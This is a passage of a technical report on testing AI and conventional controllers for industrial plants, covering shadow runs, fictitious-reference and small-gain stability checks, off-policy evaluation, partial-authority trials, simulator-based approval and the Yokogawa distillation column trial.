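Suppose the engineer alternates the valve by 10 units up and 10 units down every minute, on top of the incumbent's output. Leaving out the noise, the readings settle into a regular swing, and the engineer calculates the fictitious reference for the aggressive candidate:

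| Size of the swing in either direction | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, °C | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Valve, units | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| Fictitious reference, °C | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Temperature divided by fictitious reference | 1.4 | 22 |

If the aggressive candidate had been running plant B, a setpoint wobble of 0.05 °C would have made the temperature swing by more than a degree. An owner who requires the temperature to move no more than three times as far as the setpoint can reject the candidate for plant B on this evidence, but not for plant A. The engineer has judged the candidate using data from another controller, without estimating a or b.

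The data have ruled out the candidate for poor performance, which doesn't always mean instability. On a reactor where the aggressive candidate had a factor of −0.9, the ratio would be about 20, but the loop would be stable. Few owners would want an unstable controller or a stable one that performs this poorly, so the distinction rarely matters when rejecting a candidate.

The choice of experiment matters more when a candidate passes. In the same experiment on plant B, the gentle candidate passes easily with a ratio of 0.04, although it is unstable on that plant. The experiment missed the problem because the candidate causes slow drift, while the valve alternated every minute. Slower valve changes would have raised the ratio to as much as 4. Passing means only that the experiments so far have not ruled the candidate out, and an unsuitable experiment may not rule out any candidate.

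An ordinary shadow log gives misleading results, because the incumbent's setpoint never changes and noise causes all the movement, but the calculation attributes that movement to the setpoint. For a candidate with gain k, the fictitious reference is then (1 − 2/k)x. The ratio is 1.2 for the aggressive candidate and 0.25 for the gentle one, on both plants. For a candidate with k = 2.1, which is almost a copy of the incumbent, it is 21. By this measure, the gentle candidate would look best and the near-copy worst. Wang and Safonov leave out noise and disturbances for simplicity, so an engineer who uses their method on a real plant should make the deliberate changes much larger than the disturbances.

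Wang and Safonov's main result is a strong stability guarantee for a controller that keeps switching while it operates. The system repeatedly scores a finite set of candidates on the data so far and changes controller when another candidate's score is better by a set amount. If at least one candidate stabilizes the plant, the system ends up stable, with no assumptions about the plant's equation. Before then, it may connect candidates that do not stabilize the plant, and it drops them only after another candidate scores sufficiently better. The guarantee therefore does not assure an owner that a particular candidate is safe to connect for the first time.

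The guarantee also depends on the choice of score. Wang and Safonov score each candidate by the largest ratio so far of the error and control effort to the fictitious reference. They contrast this with an older method that assigns a plant model to each candidate and chooses the candidate whose model has the lowest prediction error. In simulations, when none of the models was close enough to the real plant, the older method could discard a stabilizing controller and settle permanently on a destabilizing one.

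Tuning a controller with the fictitious reference has a similar risk. *Simple controller design to achieve iso-damping robustness* notes that an established tuning method of this kind can produce a controller that destabilizes the loop. The paper proposes minimizing a different objective function, which should become extremely large for such controllers, so that engineers can detect them before connecting them.

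The fictitious reference may be hard to calculate for many AI controllers. Wang and Safonov require a candidate whose path from setpoint to output has a stable inverse. A neural network that turns 50 measurements into 12 actions, as BCOOLER did, may have no single setpoint among its inputs. Several inputs may also lead to the same action, in which case the inverse is not unique.

### A crystallizer controller that failed its check

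A check can also be too strict. Kergus (2020) designed controllers for a continuous crystallizer, a vessel that produces pure crystals from a liquid, in *Data-driven control of infinite dimensional systems*. The process needs feedback because it oscillates by itself at the desired concentration, and the oscillation can spoil the crystals.

Kergus started from the plant's response at 500 frequencies, calculated from an equation for the crystallizer rather than measured. From these values she computed an ideal controller that would give exactly the desired behaviour, but its full version had 182 internal states. She then reduced it to a two-state controller, K₂, and checked whether K₂ would still stabilize the plant.

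The check uses the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability if the difference between two controllers is below a limit. The more strongly the loop responds to that difference, the lower the limit. For the crystallizer, the limit was about 0.018. The difference for K₂ was 2,121.8, more than 100,000 times the limit. The test could confirm stability for a reduction to seven states but no further.

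Yet K₂ appeared to work in a simulation with a detailed model of the crystallizer, where it brought the concentration to its new target with an overshoot of about 20%. In a second check, Kergus calculated the frequency response the closed loop would have with K₂, separated it into stable and unstable parts, and concluded that K₂ stabilizes the plant. All three calculations rely on descriptions of the same process, so they don't show that K₂ would work on a real crystallizer.

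The reactor shows why the small-gain test is so strict. On plant A, with the incumbent in control, one unit of valve movement changes the temperature by at most 0.33 °C once the loop has settled. Any gain that differs from the incumbent's by less than 3 therefore passes the test, which means gains up to 5. The true limit is 19. The test depends only on the size of the difference, not its direction, and in this loop a higher gain mostly helps. The aggressive candidate, with a gain of 11, would fail the test on plant A even though it is the best of the three controllers there.

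Failing such a test is therefore only weak evidence against a candidate, while passing it is strong evidence in its favor if the plant data and the assumptions are right. With unfalsified control, however, a failure is informative and a pass may mean little. An engineer who reports only that a controller "passed the stability check" has not told the owner which kind of test it passed, and the owner needs to know that to judge the result.

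### Testing a candidate on a thousand possible plants

Instead of a single estimate of the plant, an engineer can work with many plants that are all consistent with the data. Guerrero, González and Rojas (2026), in *UQ-ACE*, use this idea to retune PID controllers. They build on an earlier method, ACE, that looks for the smallest change to a controller's settings that would make it meet its performance limits. ACE can propose settings that make the plant unstable, and UQ-ACE adds a screen to catch them:

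1. The method begins with records of the plant under a number of earlier controllers, 30 in the main experiment.
2. It fits a simple nonlinear equation to these records and draws 1,000 versions of it, each with plausible coefficients.
3. For every proposed controller, it calculates whether the closed loop would be stable in each version, with a small margin.
4. If at least 97% of the versions are stable, the controller goes on to a trial on the plant. Otherwise the method rejects it untested.
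5. The data from the trial update the set of plausible plants before the next proposal.

Guerrero and colleagues tested this on a simulated compressor, starting from three different controllers and repeating the search 100 times for each. When the method could use both the flow and the pressure, the averages for the three starting points fell in these ranges:

| | With the screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
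| Trials per search | 19 to 21 | 30 to 34 |
| Unstable trials per search | 0 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Searches that found a suitable controller | 98 to 100% | 95 to 97% |

The screen prevented all the unstable trials, and the searches needed fewer trials overall. In a second experiment, where the method used only the pressure and the past inputs, no trial was unstable even without the screen. The screen still rejected two to four proposals per search. Many of those rejections were probably unnecessary, although the searches with and without the screen did not propose exactly the same controllers.

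The calculated probability of stability depends partly on the engineer's prior assumptions. Guerrero and colleagues evaluated one candidate with the same data under two different assumptions about which terms in the equation are likely to matter, and got probabilities of 0.60 and 0.23. Both fall short of the required 0.97, so the decision would have been the same. The margin also had a large influence. The typical factor was 0.9990 for this candidate and 0.9993 for the original controller. Both are below 1, yet the original controller received a probability of zero.

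The records from 30 controllers are important because, as Gustavsson and colleagues had shown, alternating between two gains can reveal a plant that one fixed gain conceals, and 30 sets of gains should reveal more. With a log from a single incumbent, the prior assumptions could determine the answer. On the reactor, the aggressive candidate is unstable if b is above about 0.19. If the engineer has no preference among values of a and considers every b between 0 and 0.2 equally likely, the shadow log leaves that belief unchanged, and the candidate has a 94% probability of being stable. If the engineer instead allows values of b up to 0.4, the probability is 47% with the same log.

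All the results come from simulation, and the stability check applies only near one operating point. Guerrero and colleagues list nonlinear controllers as future work, so the method does not yet cover most AI candidates. Testing a candidate on many plausible plants is easier to extend to AI controllers, since an engineer can simulate a neural network on each plant instead of calculating a factor.

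### Reweighting the incumbent's results

Off-policy evaluation, a method from reinforcement learning, uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. It gives more weight to the log entries that the new policy would have produced more often than the old one.

Consider a chiller plant that uses 400 kW at a setpoint of 44°F and 392 kW at 45°F. The incumbent picks 44°F at random 80% of the time and 45°F the other 20%. The candidate would do the reverse. Each entry's weight is the candidate's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the incumbent's:

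- Of 100 log entries, 80 are at 44°F, and each has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
- The other 20 are at 45°F, and each has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- The weighted average is (80 × 0.25 × 400 + 20 × 4 × 392)/100 = 393.6 kW.

This is exactly what the candidate would use on average, and the calculation needed no model of the chiller. However, it required the incumbent to choose at random and to try both setpoints. In any situation, the incumbent must have had some chance of taking each action the candidate might take, a requirement called overlap.

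Most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same situation. If the incumbent always chooses 44°F and the candidate would choose 45°F, the log has no entries at 45°F to reweight. In the reactor, the incumbent and the candidates choose the same valve position only when the temperature is exactly at its setpoint. A shadow log then contains no data that off-policy evaluation can use, however many years it covers.

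Operators add some variety to the logged settings when they override the controller, but they usually have a reason. If they lower the chilled water setpoint whenever they expect a hot afternoon, the entries with low setpoints will show high power use, partly because of the heat. Reweighting would attribute the heat's effect to the setpoint unless the log also recorded what the operators expected.

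Excitation creates overlap between the incumbent's valve positions and a candidate's, though sometimes very little. The random variation on the reactor's valve is 0.5 units. The aggressive candidate would typically set the valve 1.4 units from the incumbent's usual position, and the variation goes that far in the right direction only about once in 400 readings. The gentle candidate would differ by only 0.25 units, so the valve is often close to where that candidate would set it.

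In the chiller example, each setpoint affected only the power at that moment. When an action changes later states, each log entry has to be a whole sequence of actions, and its weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. Even if the incumbent chooses the candidate's action with a probability of 0.9 at every step, independently of the other steps, the probability that all 100 actions in a sequence match is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. That is fewer than 3 sequences in 100,000. With one action a minute, the engineer would wait about seven years on average for the first match. That sequence would have a weight of almost 38,000, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the weather during those 100 minutes.

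Shorter sequences match completely more often (35% of ten-step sequences would), but ten steps may be too few to show the effects that matter, such as the gentle candidate's slow drift on plant B.

### Weighting by how often each state occurs

Other methods avoid the long products by comparing state distributions. They estimate how often the plant would be in each state under the candidate, rather than how likely a whole sequence is, and weight the log entries accordingly.

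Suppose a plant is either normal or hot, and the incumbent switches between low and high cooling at random, half the time each. The log shows how often the plant was hot at the next reading:

| Present state | Hot next after low cooling | Hot next after high cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 5% |
| Hot | 50% | 20% |

The candidate would always use low cooling. In the long run, the plant must become hot as often as it stops being hot, so if h is the share of time it is hot, then 0.2(1 − h) = 0.5h, which gives h = 0.29. The same calculation with the incumbent's average probabilities gives 0.16. Hot readings would therefore be 1.8 times as common under the candidate, so each hot entry in the log gets 1.8 times the weight. Low-cooling entries also have their weight doubled, because the incumbent used low cooling only half the time, and high-cooling entries get zero weight.

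These weights do not depend on the length of the log. Matching whole sequences would not have worked here, because the incumbent's random choices would agree with the candidate's for 100 steps in a row with a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰.

The method still needs overlap in every state that the candidate would reach. If the incumbent always used high cooling when the plant was hot, the 50% in the table would be missing, and no calculation could replace it. The state description must also include everything that affects what happens next. Leaving out the outdoor temperature or a delayed valve movement can distort the estimated frequencies, much as the missing state distorted the check on the delayed reactor.

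With two states, an engineer can count transitions by hand. A chiller plant with 50 continuous measurements never visits exactly the same state twice, so a learned function has to estimate the weights, and its errors are hard to detect from the log alone. The long-run version also assumes that the plant settles into a steady pattern, which may never happen in a trial across several seasons. Its average would also leave out a dangerous first hour after the handover.

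Unstable candidates are the hardest to check, because they drive the plant into states that the incumbent prevents. On plant B, the aggressive candidate's swings reach about 5 °C from the setpoint, but the incumbent's log has no readings that far out to reweight.

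## Moving from shadow running to partial authority

Operators have to let a candidate influence the plant to get readings from the states the candidate would reach. Partial authority reduces the risk by letting the candidate control the plant only within set limits, periods or conditions, while the incumbent stays ready to take over.

### Sharing the valve

One way to limit a candidate is to blend its output with the incumbent's. Take the reactor whose hot water needs an extra minute to reach the jacket, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t−1). The incumbent has a gain of 2 and the candidate a gain of 11. If the candidate supplies a share s of the valve command and the incumbent supplies the rest, then

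u = −(1 − s) × 2x − s × 11x = −(2 + 9s)x.

The blended gain is therefore 2 + 9s. In this reactor, the square of the factor by which a swing changes each minute is a tenth of the gain, or

0.2 + 0.9s.

This holds once the response oscillates, which it does at any share above about 0.003.

| Candidate's share | Gain | Squared factor per minute | What a swing does | Typical deviation, °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
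| 0 | 2 | no swing | – | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.425 | halves in 1.6 minutes | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.65 | halves in 3.2 minutes | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 8.75 | 0.875 | halves in 10 minutes | 0.24 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.1 | doubles in 15 minutes | never settles |

The trial at 0.75 passes by most standards, since a 1 °C swing shrinks to about 0.02 °C within an hour. A team that recorded only pass or fail would have three passes in a row and might well move on to full authority, which fails. The failure can be predicted from the measured factors, because their three squares lie on a straight line that reaches 1 at a share of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

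Average performance is a much weaker warning sign. At half share, the temperature is about as steady as under the incumbent, and at a quarter share it is slightly steadier. An owner who wants the steadiest temperature could leave the candidate at a quarter share permanently.

In a real trial, the measurements are noisy. An engineer can estimate the squared factor by regressing each temperature on the two before it and reversing the sign of the second coefficient. With 400 readings at each share, the standard errors are about 0.045, 0.04 and 0.025. After the first two stages, the line predicts 1.10 for full authority with a standard error of 0.15, which doesn't rule out a stable loop. The third stage reduces that error to about 0.04, so it is worth spending seven hours on it before moving from half share to full authority.

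With data from the first stage, we can tell this reactor from the one with no delay and a longer memory, which we could not do from the shadow log. The delayed reactor's coefficient rises to 0.425 at a quarter share, while the longer-memory reactor's stays at 0.2 for every share. After 400 readings, the two values are about five standard errors apart.

### When the extrapolation breaks down

The straight line depends on the delay staying at one minute. Suppose the reactor can also run with its circulation pump at half speed, so the water takes two minutes. The loop then becomes unstable at a share of about 0.50. A share of 0.75 that passed every test at full pump speed would produce growing swings soon after the pump slowed down.

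A change in operating conditions can also alter performance without making the plant unstable. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) tested one unchanged controller with the same movement on four simulated plants, each reconstructed from a different discharge of the same machine. The controller recovered from the initial offset and followed the movement every time, but the overshoot was 6.2 mm on one plant and 36.8 mm on another. A trial under the conditions that produced the smaller overshoot would have been a poor guide to performance under the conditions that produced the larger one.

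Saturation can distort the measurement. Once the valve's limits stop the swings from growing, the measured factor is 1 however unstable the loop is, and a point recorded there would make the line look flatter than it is. Saturation is also dangerous on a plant that is unstable by itself, because a large disturbance can require more correction than the valve can give.

A neural network adds its own nonlinearity. It may respond in proportion to deviations of 0.2 °C but much more sharply to deviations of 2 °C, so a trial with only small deviations would not show the sharper response. An engineer can check for this before the trial by plotting the network's outputs over a range of temperatures.

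Some actions can't be blended. A chiller is either on or off, and the average of two sound plans may be a bad one. If the incumbent would steer left around an obstacle and the candidate would steer right, averaging their commands equally would drive the car into it. For such actions, the owner has to limit which equipment the candidate controls or when it has control. Zhan and colleagues limited the equipment, starting with 4 of the 11 cooling units in their data centre.

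### Full gain within a narrow band

Another way to limit the candidate is to let it choose any valve position within a few units of the incumbent's current command. Under the incumbent, a lasting push of one valve unit changes the delayed reactor's temperature by at most 0.33 °C. With a limit of 3 units, the candidate can therefore add at most 1 °C to the deviation, whatever it outputs. On plant B, where the valve is twice as strong, the same limit allows at most 2 °C.

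The candidate still responds to small deviations with its full gain, so any instability shows up while its effects are too small to do harm. Without noise, the candidate with a gain of 11 would keep the delayed reactor swinging by about 0.4 °C to either side. Under the gentle candidate, plant B would drift to 2 °C from the setpoint and stay there. A blended trial of the candidate with a gain of 11 shows no lasting swing until its share reaches 0.89.

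The band has to follow the incumbent's command. If the engineer instead limited plant B's valve to 3 units either side of its middle position, the largest possible correction would be 0.6 °C a minute. A deviation above 6 °C grows faster than that, so neither controller could bring it back.

The bound assumes a linear plant that the incumbent stabilizes by itself. Years of normal operation are good evidence that it does. If the incumbent has an integral term, it will slowly cancel a constant push from the candidate, and the temperature will look normal. The engineer will then see the problem in the incumbent's output, which will settle several units from its usual value.

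### Control in some states and not in others

A candidate may be better than the incumbent in only some conditions. Gassert and Althoff designed a training method in which a learning agent takes over only in states where it is estimated to do better. They call the method shadow mode, but the plant receives the agent's actions in those states, so it is partial authority by this report's definitions.

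They compare two rules for choosing who acts:

- The agent outputs an extra number between 0 and 1 along with its action. If the number exceeds a threshold, the agent's action goes to the plant, and otherwise the incumbent's does.
- The agent estimates the total future reward after its own action and after the incumbent's, and the action with the higher estimate goes to the plant.

In the test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a square, usually with a wall in the way. The incumbent always headed straight for the goal, so it got stuck whenever the wall blocked its path. An agent trained without the incumbent failed to learn the task. With either rule, the agent and incumbent together did better than the incumbent alone, although the incumbent still chose over 90% of the actions. In the mapped example, the agent took over mainly behind the wall, where the incumbent got stuck.

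Under the first rule, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal left everything to the incumbent and learned nothing useful. Adding a penalty for proposing actions far from the incumbent's fixed this. The second rule worked without the penalty but performed slightly worse.

The method suits plants where the incumbent has a known weakness, such as at start-up or very low load. But the estimates start out random, so under the second rule the agent's actions reach the plant more often early in training, as Gassert and Althoff note. In their test, the point stayed where it was after a collision, but the owner of a chemical plant would want to keep those early actions within the narrow band described above.

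Dividing the states between two controllers can also make a plant unstable, even if each controller would stabilize it alone. Suppose a plant has two temperature deviations, p and q. In one minute, controller 1 turns (p, q) into (2q, 0), and controller 2 turns it into (0, 2p). Either controller alone removes any deviation within two minutes. But if controller 1 acts whenever q is larger and controller 2 acts whenever p is larger, a plant that starts at (0, 1) goes to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0), and the deviation doubles every minute. Accurate estimates of future reward would rule out this division, but the agent has to learn them from data, so the team should also test the two controllers in combination.

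### Approval in a simulator

Before any trial, an owner has to decide whether a candidate controller is safe enough to try. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that ends in one of three decisions: deploy, do not deploy or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional controller stays in control of the plant.

The procedure tests the candidate in a simulator under stresses such as sensor noise, actuator delay and drift. Each run gets a score that falls with rule violations, bad worst cases and slow recovery, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The procedure then looks for the boundary between the conditions the candidate can handle and those it can't:

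1. A statistical model estimates the score at untested conditions, along with its own uncertainty.
2. The next simulation goes to a condition where the estimated score is close to 0.8, the uncertainty is high and the plant is likely to operate.
3. The result updates the model, and the search continues.

For the blended reactor, such a search would run few simulations with no delay and many with delays between one and two minutes, where the 0.75 share becomes unstable. Jang and colleagues needed 152 simulations per candidate with this kind of search and 185 to 320 with the other methods they tried.

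A second model, trained on other controllers, turns the search results into an estimate of the candidate's risk. The procedure adds a safety margin based on how much this model underestimated the risk of 500 further controllers whose safety was known. It approves the candidate if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, rejects it if the estimate alone is above 5%, and abstains otherwise.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. On average, 4.4% of the controllers the procedure approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The procedure reached a definite decision on an average of 88.6% of controllers and abstained on the rest. Without the option to abstain, its false approval rate rose to 16.4%.

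The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits approvals of unsafe controllers to 10% of all the controllers tested, not 10% of those approved. If the procedure approved 20 controllers out of 100 and 10 of them were unsafe, the guarantee would still hold. The 4.4% was measured in two simulators.

It also requires that the simulations used to check the 500 controllers be separate from those used in the search, and that the candidate come from the same kind of training as the 500. An owner who trains many controllers and submits the best one breaks the second condition. Picking the best one also favours controllers that exploit the simulator's errors.

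The procedure depends most on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. When the actual conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, false approvals rose to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, they reached 19.4%, or 9.2% if the procedure kept recalibrating. All these tests took place in simulation, and Jang and colleagues don't claim that the procedure closes the gap between simulator and plant. They recommend combining it with checks of the simulator and a shadow run, which would help show whether the assumed noise and weather are realistic.

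### Running the trial

The joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 recommends that owners test an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, which can include real control hardware, and only then on the working plant. Owners should also set thresholds for going back to non-AI control. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the choice of thresholds to the owner. The 2026 US guidance described in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* covers security, such as verifying users and devices, but not the conditions for giving a controller authority over a plant.

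A useful trial starts with a written prediction, because once the results are in, it is too easy to find a model that would have predicted them. For the reactor, the team could predict the squared factor at the next share. After the stages at 0.25 and 0.5, the line predicts 0.875 for a share of 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.09. For a chiller plant, the team might predict energy use and water temperature at several loads.

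The team then limits the size of the candidate's moves, by share or by band, and makes the first handover without a jump in the valve. A cautious limit on the valve's rate of change can make a stable loop unstable, so the prediction has to include it. At a share of 0.75, a 1 °C swing requires the valve to move by up to 9 units in a minute. A limit of 5 units a minute would make the valve lag behind the command, adding to the delay that causes this reactor's instability.

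Next, the team disturbs the plant on purpose, because a candidate that takes over while the plant is steady may have almost nothing to do. Setpoint steps of 1 °C in both directions would make the reactor's response easy to see, since the typical deviation at a share of 0.75 is about 0.25 °C. The team should repeat the steps at low and high load and at both pump speeds, and add a disturbance of known size, such as a change in the feed.

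During these tests, the engineers check whether each swing is smaller than the last. They also compare how neighbouring loops behave with how they behaved before the trial, because the candidate can upset a loop it doesn't control. CISA's guidance also suggests using alternative sensors, which would help with mismatched thermometers like those at BCOOLER's plant.

The conditions for returning control have to be specific enough for software to apply. For the reactor, they might be:

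- The temperature is more than 2 °C from its setpoint.
- Four successive peaks rise in size, and the last is above 0.7 °C.
- The candidate misses a control step or receives an invalid reading.

The 0.7 °C in the second condition prevents false alarms. Without it, if the peaks varied at random, four in a row would be in rising order about one time in 24, and at ten peaks an hour that would stop the trial every few hours.

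At full authority, the reactor's swings would take about half an hour to grow from 0.5 °C to 2 °C, which gives an attentive operator time to react. Many plants change faster. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also warn that operators can lose the skill of running equipment by hand, which matters if the fallback is a person. After control returns to the incumbent, a person should decide whether the candidate may resume, so that the two controllers don't alternate unsupervised.

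Finally, the team compares the measurements with the prediction, which gives the closed-loop gap for that stage. If the reactor had a squared factor of 0.6 at a share of 0.75, the measurement would be three standard errors from the prediction. The model of the plant would then be wrong, and the team would have no sound basis for moving to the next share, even though the swings would die away faster than expected and the trial would look like a success. For energy savings, the team also needs to compare periods with similar weather, load and starting conditions, for example by using alternating days. Lademann and colleagues controlled the production mode and heat demand in their Darmstadt trial, but not the plant's starting state.

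### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-known process-plant trial took place at a Japanese chemical plant that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant's distillation column separates substances with similar boiling points, and weather disturbs the column's liquid level. Operators had set two of the valves by hand because attempts to automate them with conventional control had failed. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the AI controller, describes how it moved the controller from simulation to the plant.

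The controller first trained on a plant simulator. The team then checked it on past and live data, and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the AI's valve settings into the control system by hand during this evaluation. The evaluation was therefore in advisory mode, which could reveal some of the feedback that a shadow run leaves out.

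In January and February 2022, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days. The plant's existing interlocks remained in place, and staff could stop the AI and return to normal operation. Operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not considered. Yokogawa says the product met its standards throughout. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the trial later continued for almost a year and used 40% less steam than manual control, and that the plant then formally adopted the controller.

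These are the supplier's and customer's own accounts, but a plant's continued use of a controller after the trial is better evidence than a press release about the trial alone. The comparison with manual control is less informative, because the companies don't say how they allowed for differences in weather and production. The accounts also seem inconsistent about whether the controller stayed the same. According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later account, a revised, more stable model went into use after the shutdown in spring 2022. If both refer to the same shutdown, the year of operation mostly shows how the revised model performed.

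Yokogawa's accounts give no figure for how often the AI's proposals matched the operators' settings. Low agreement would not have been surprising or worrying. Staff at the plant say that the AI can operate the two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do, so some of its best proposals may have been moves that no operator would have made.

A search in October 2026 found no published plant trial that reports both shadow agreement and closed-loop results for the same controller. The closest match is the robot study *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, which compares one controller gain calculated both ways. Wu and colleagues, who replayed recorded batches from the tobacco drum, attribute part of the difficulty to varying raw materials, which prevent anyone from repeating a production run under a second controller, and to quality and safety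 limits, which often rule out live experiments. A company that has already done both a shadow run and a closed-loop trial could still publish both sets of figures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a candidate completes 30 independent trials without a violation. If the probability of a violation in each trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.095, so the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials approximates this bound. Showing that the probability is below 5%, the limit in DEPLOY-RL, takes 59 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. One violation in 30 trials would raise the upper bound to about 15%.

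Successive hours on a plant are rarely independent, because they share the same weather, raw materials and equipment faults. Yokogawa's 35 days amount to 840 hours. Suppose none of them contained a violation. The upper bound on the share of hours with a violation then depends on how long bad conditions last:

| What goes wrong together | Independent trials | Upper bound on the share of bad hours |
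|---|---|---|
| Single hours | 840 | 0.4% |
| Whole days | 35 | 8% |
| Whole weeks | 5 | 45% |

The last row is pessimistic, since few faults would affect every hour of a week. But a controller that can't cope with cold weather might fail for most of a cold spell, and 35 days may contain only one or two cold spells. A trial spread across different seasons provides more information than one with the same number of hours in a single month. The year of operation at Yokkaichi, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, is therefore much stronger evidence than the first 35 days.

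These bounds also apply only to the controller and level of authority tested. The delayed reactor could run at a share of 0.75 for years without a violation, and the bound would become very small, but full authority would still make the temperature swing out of control within hours.
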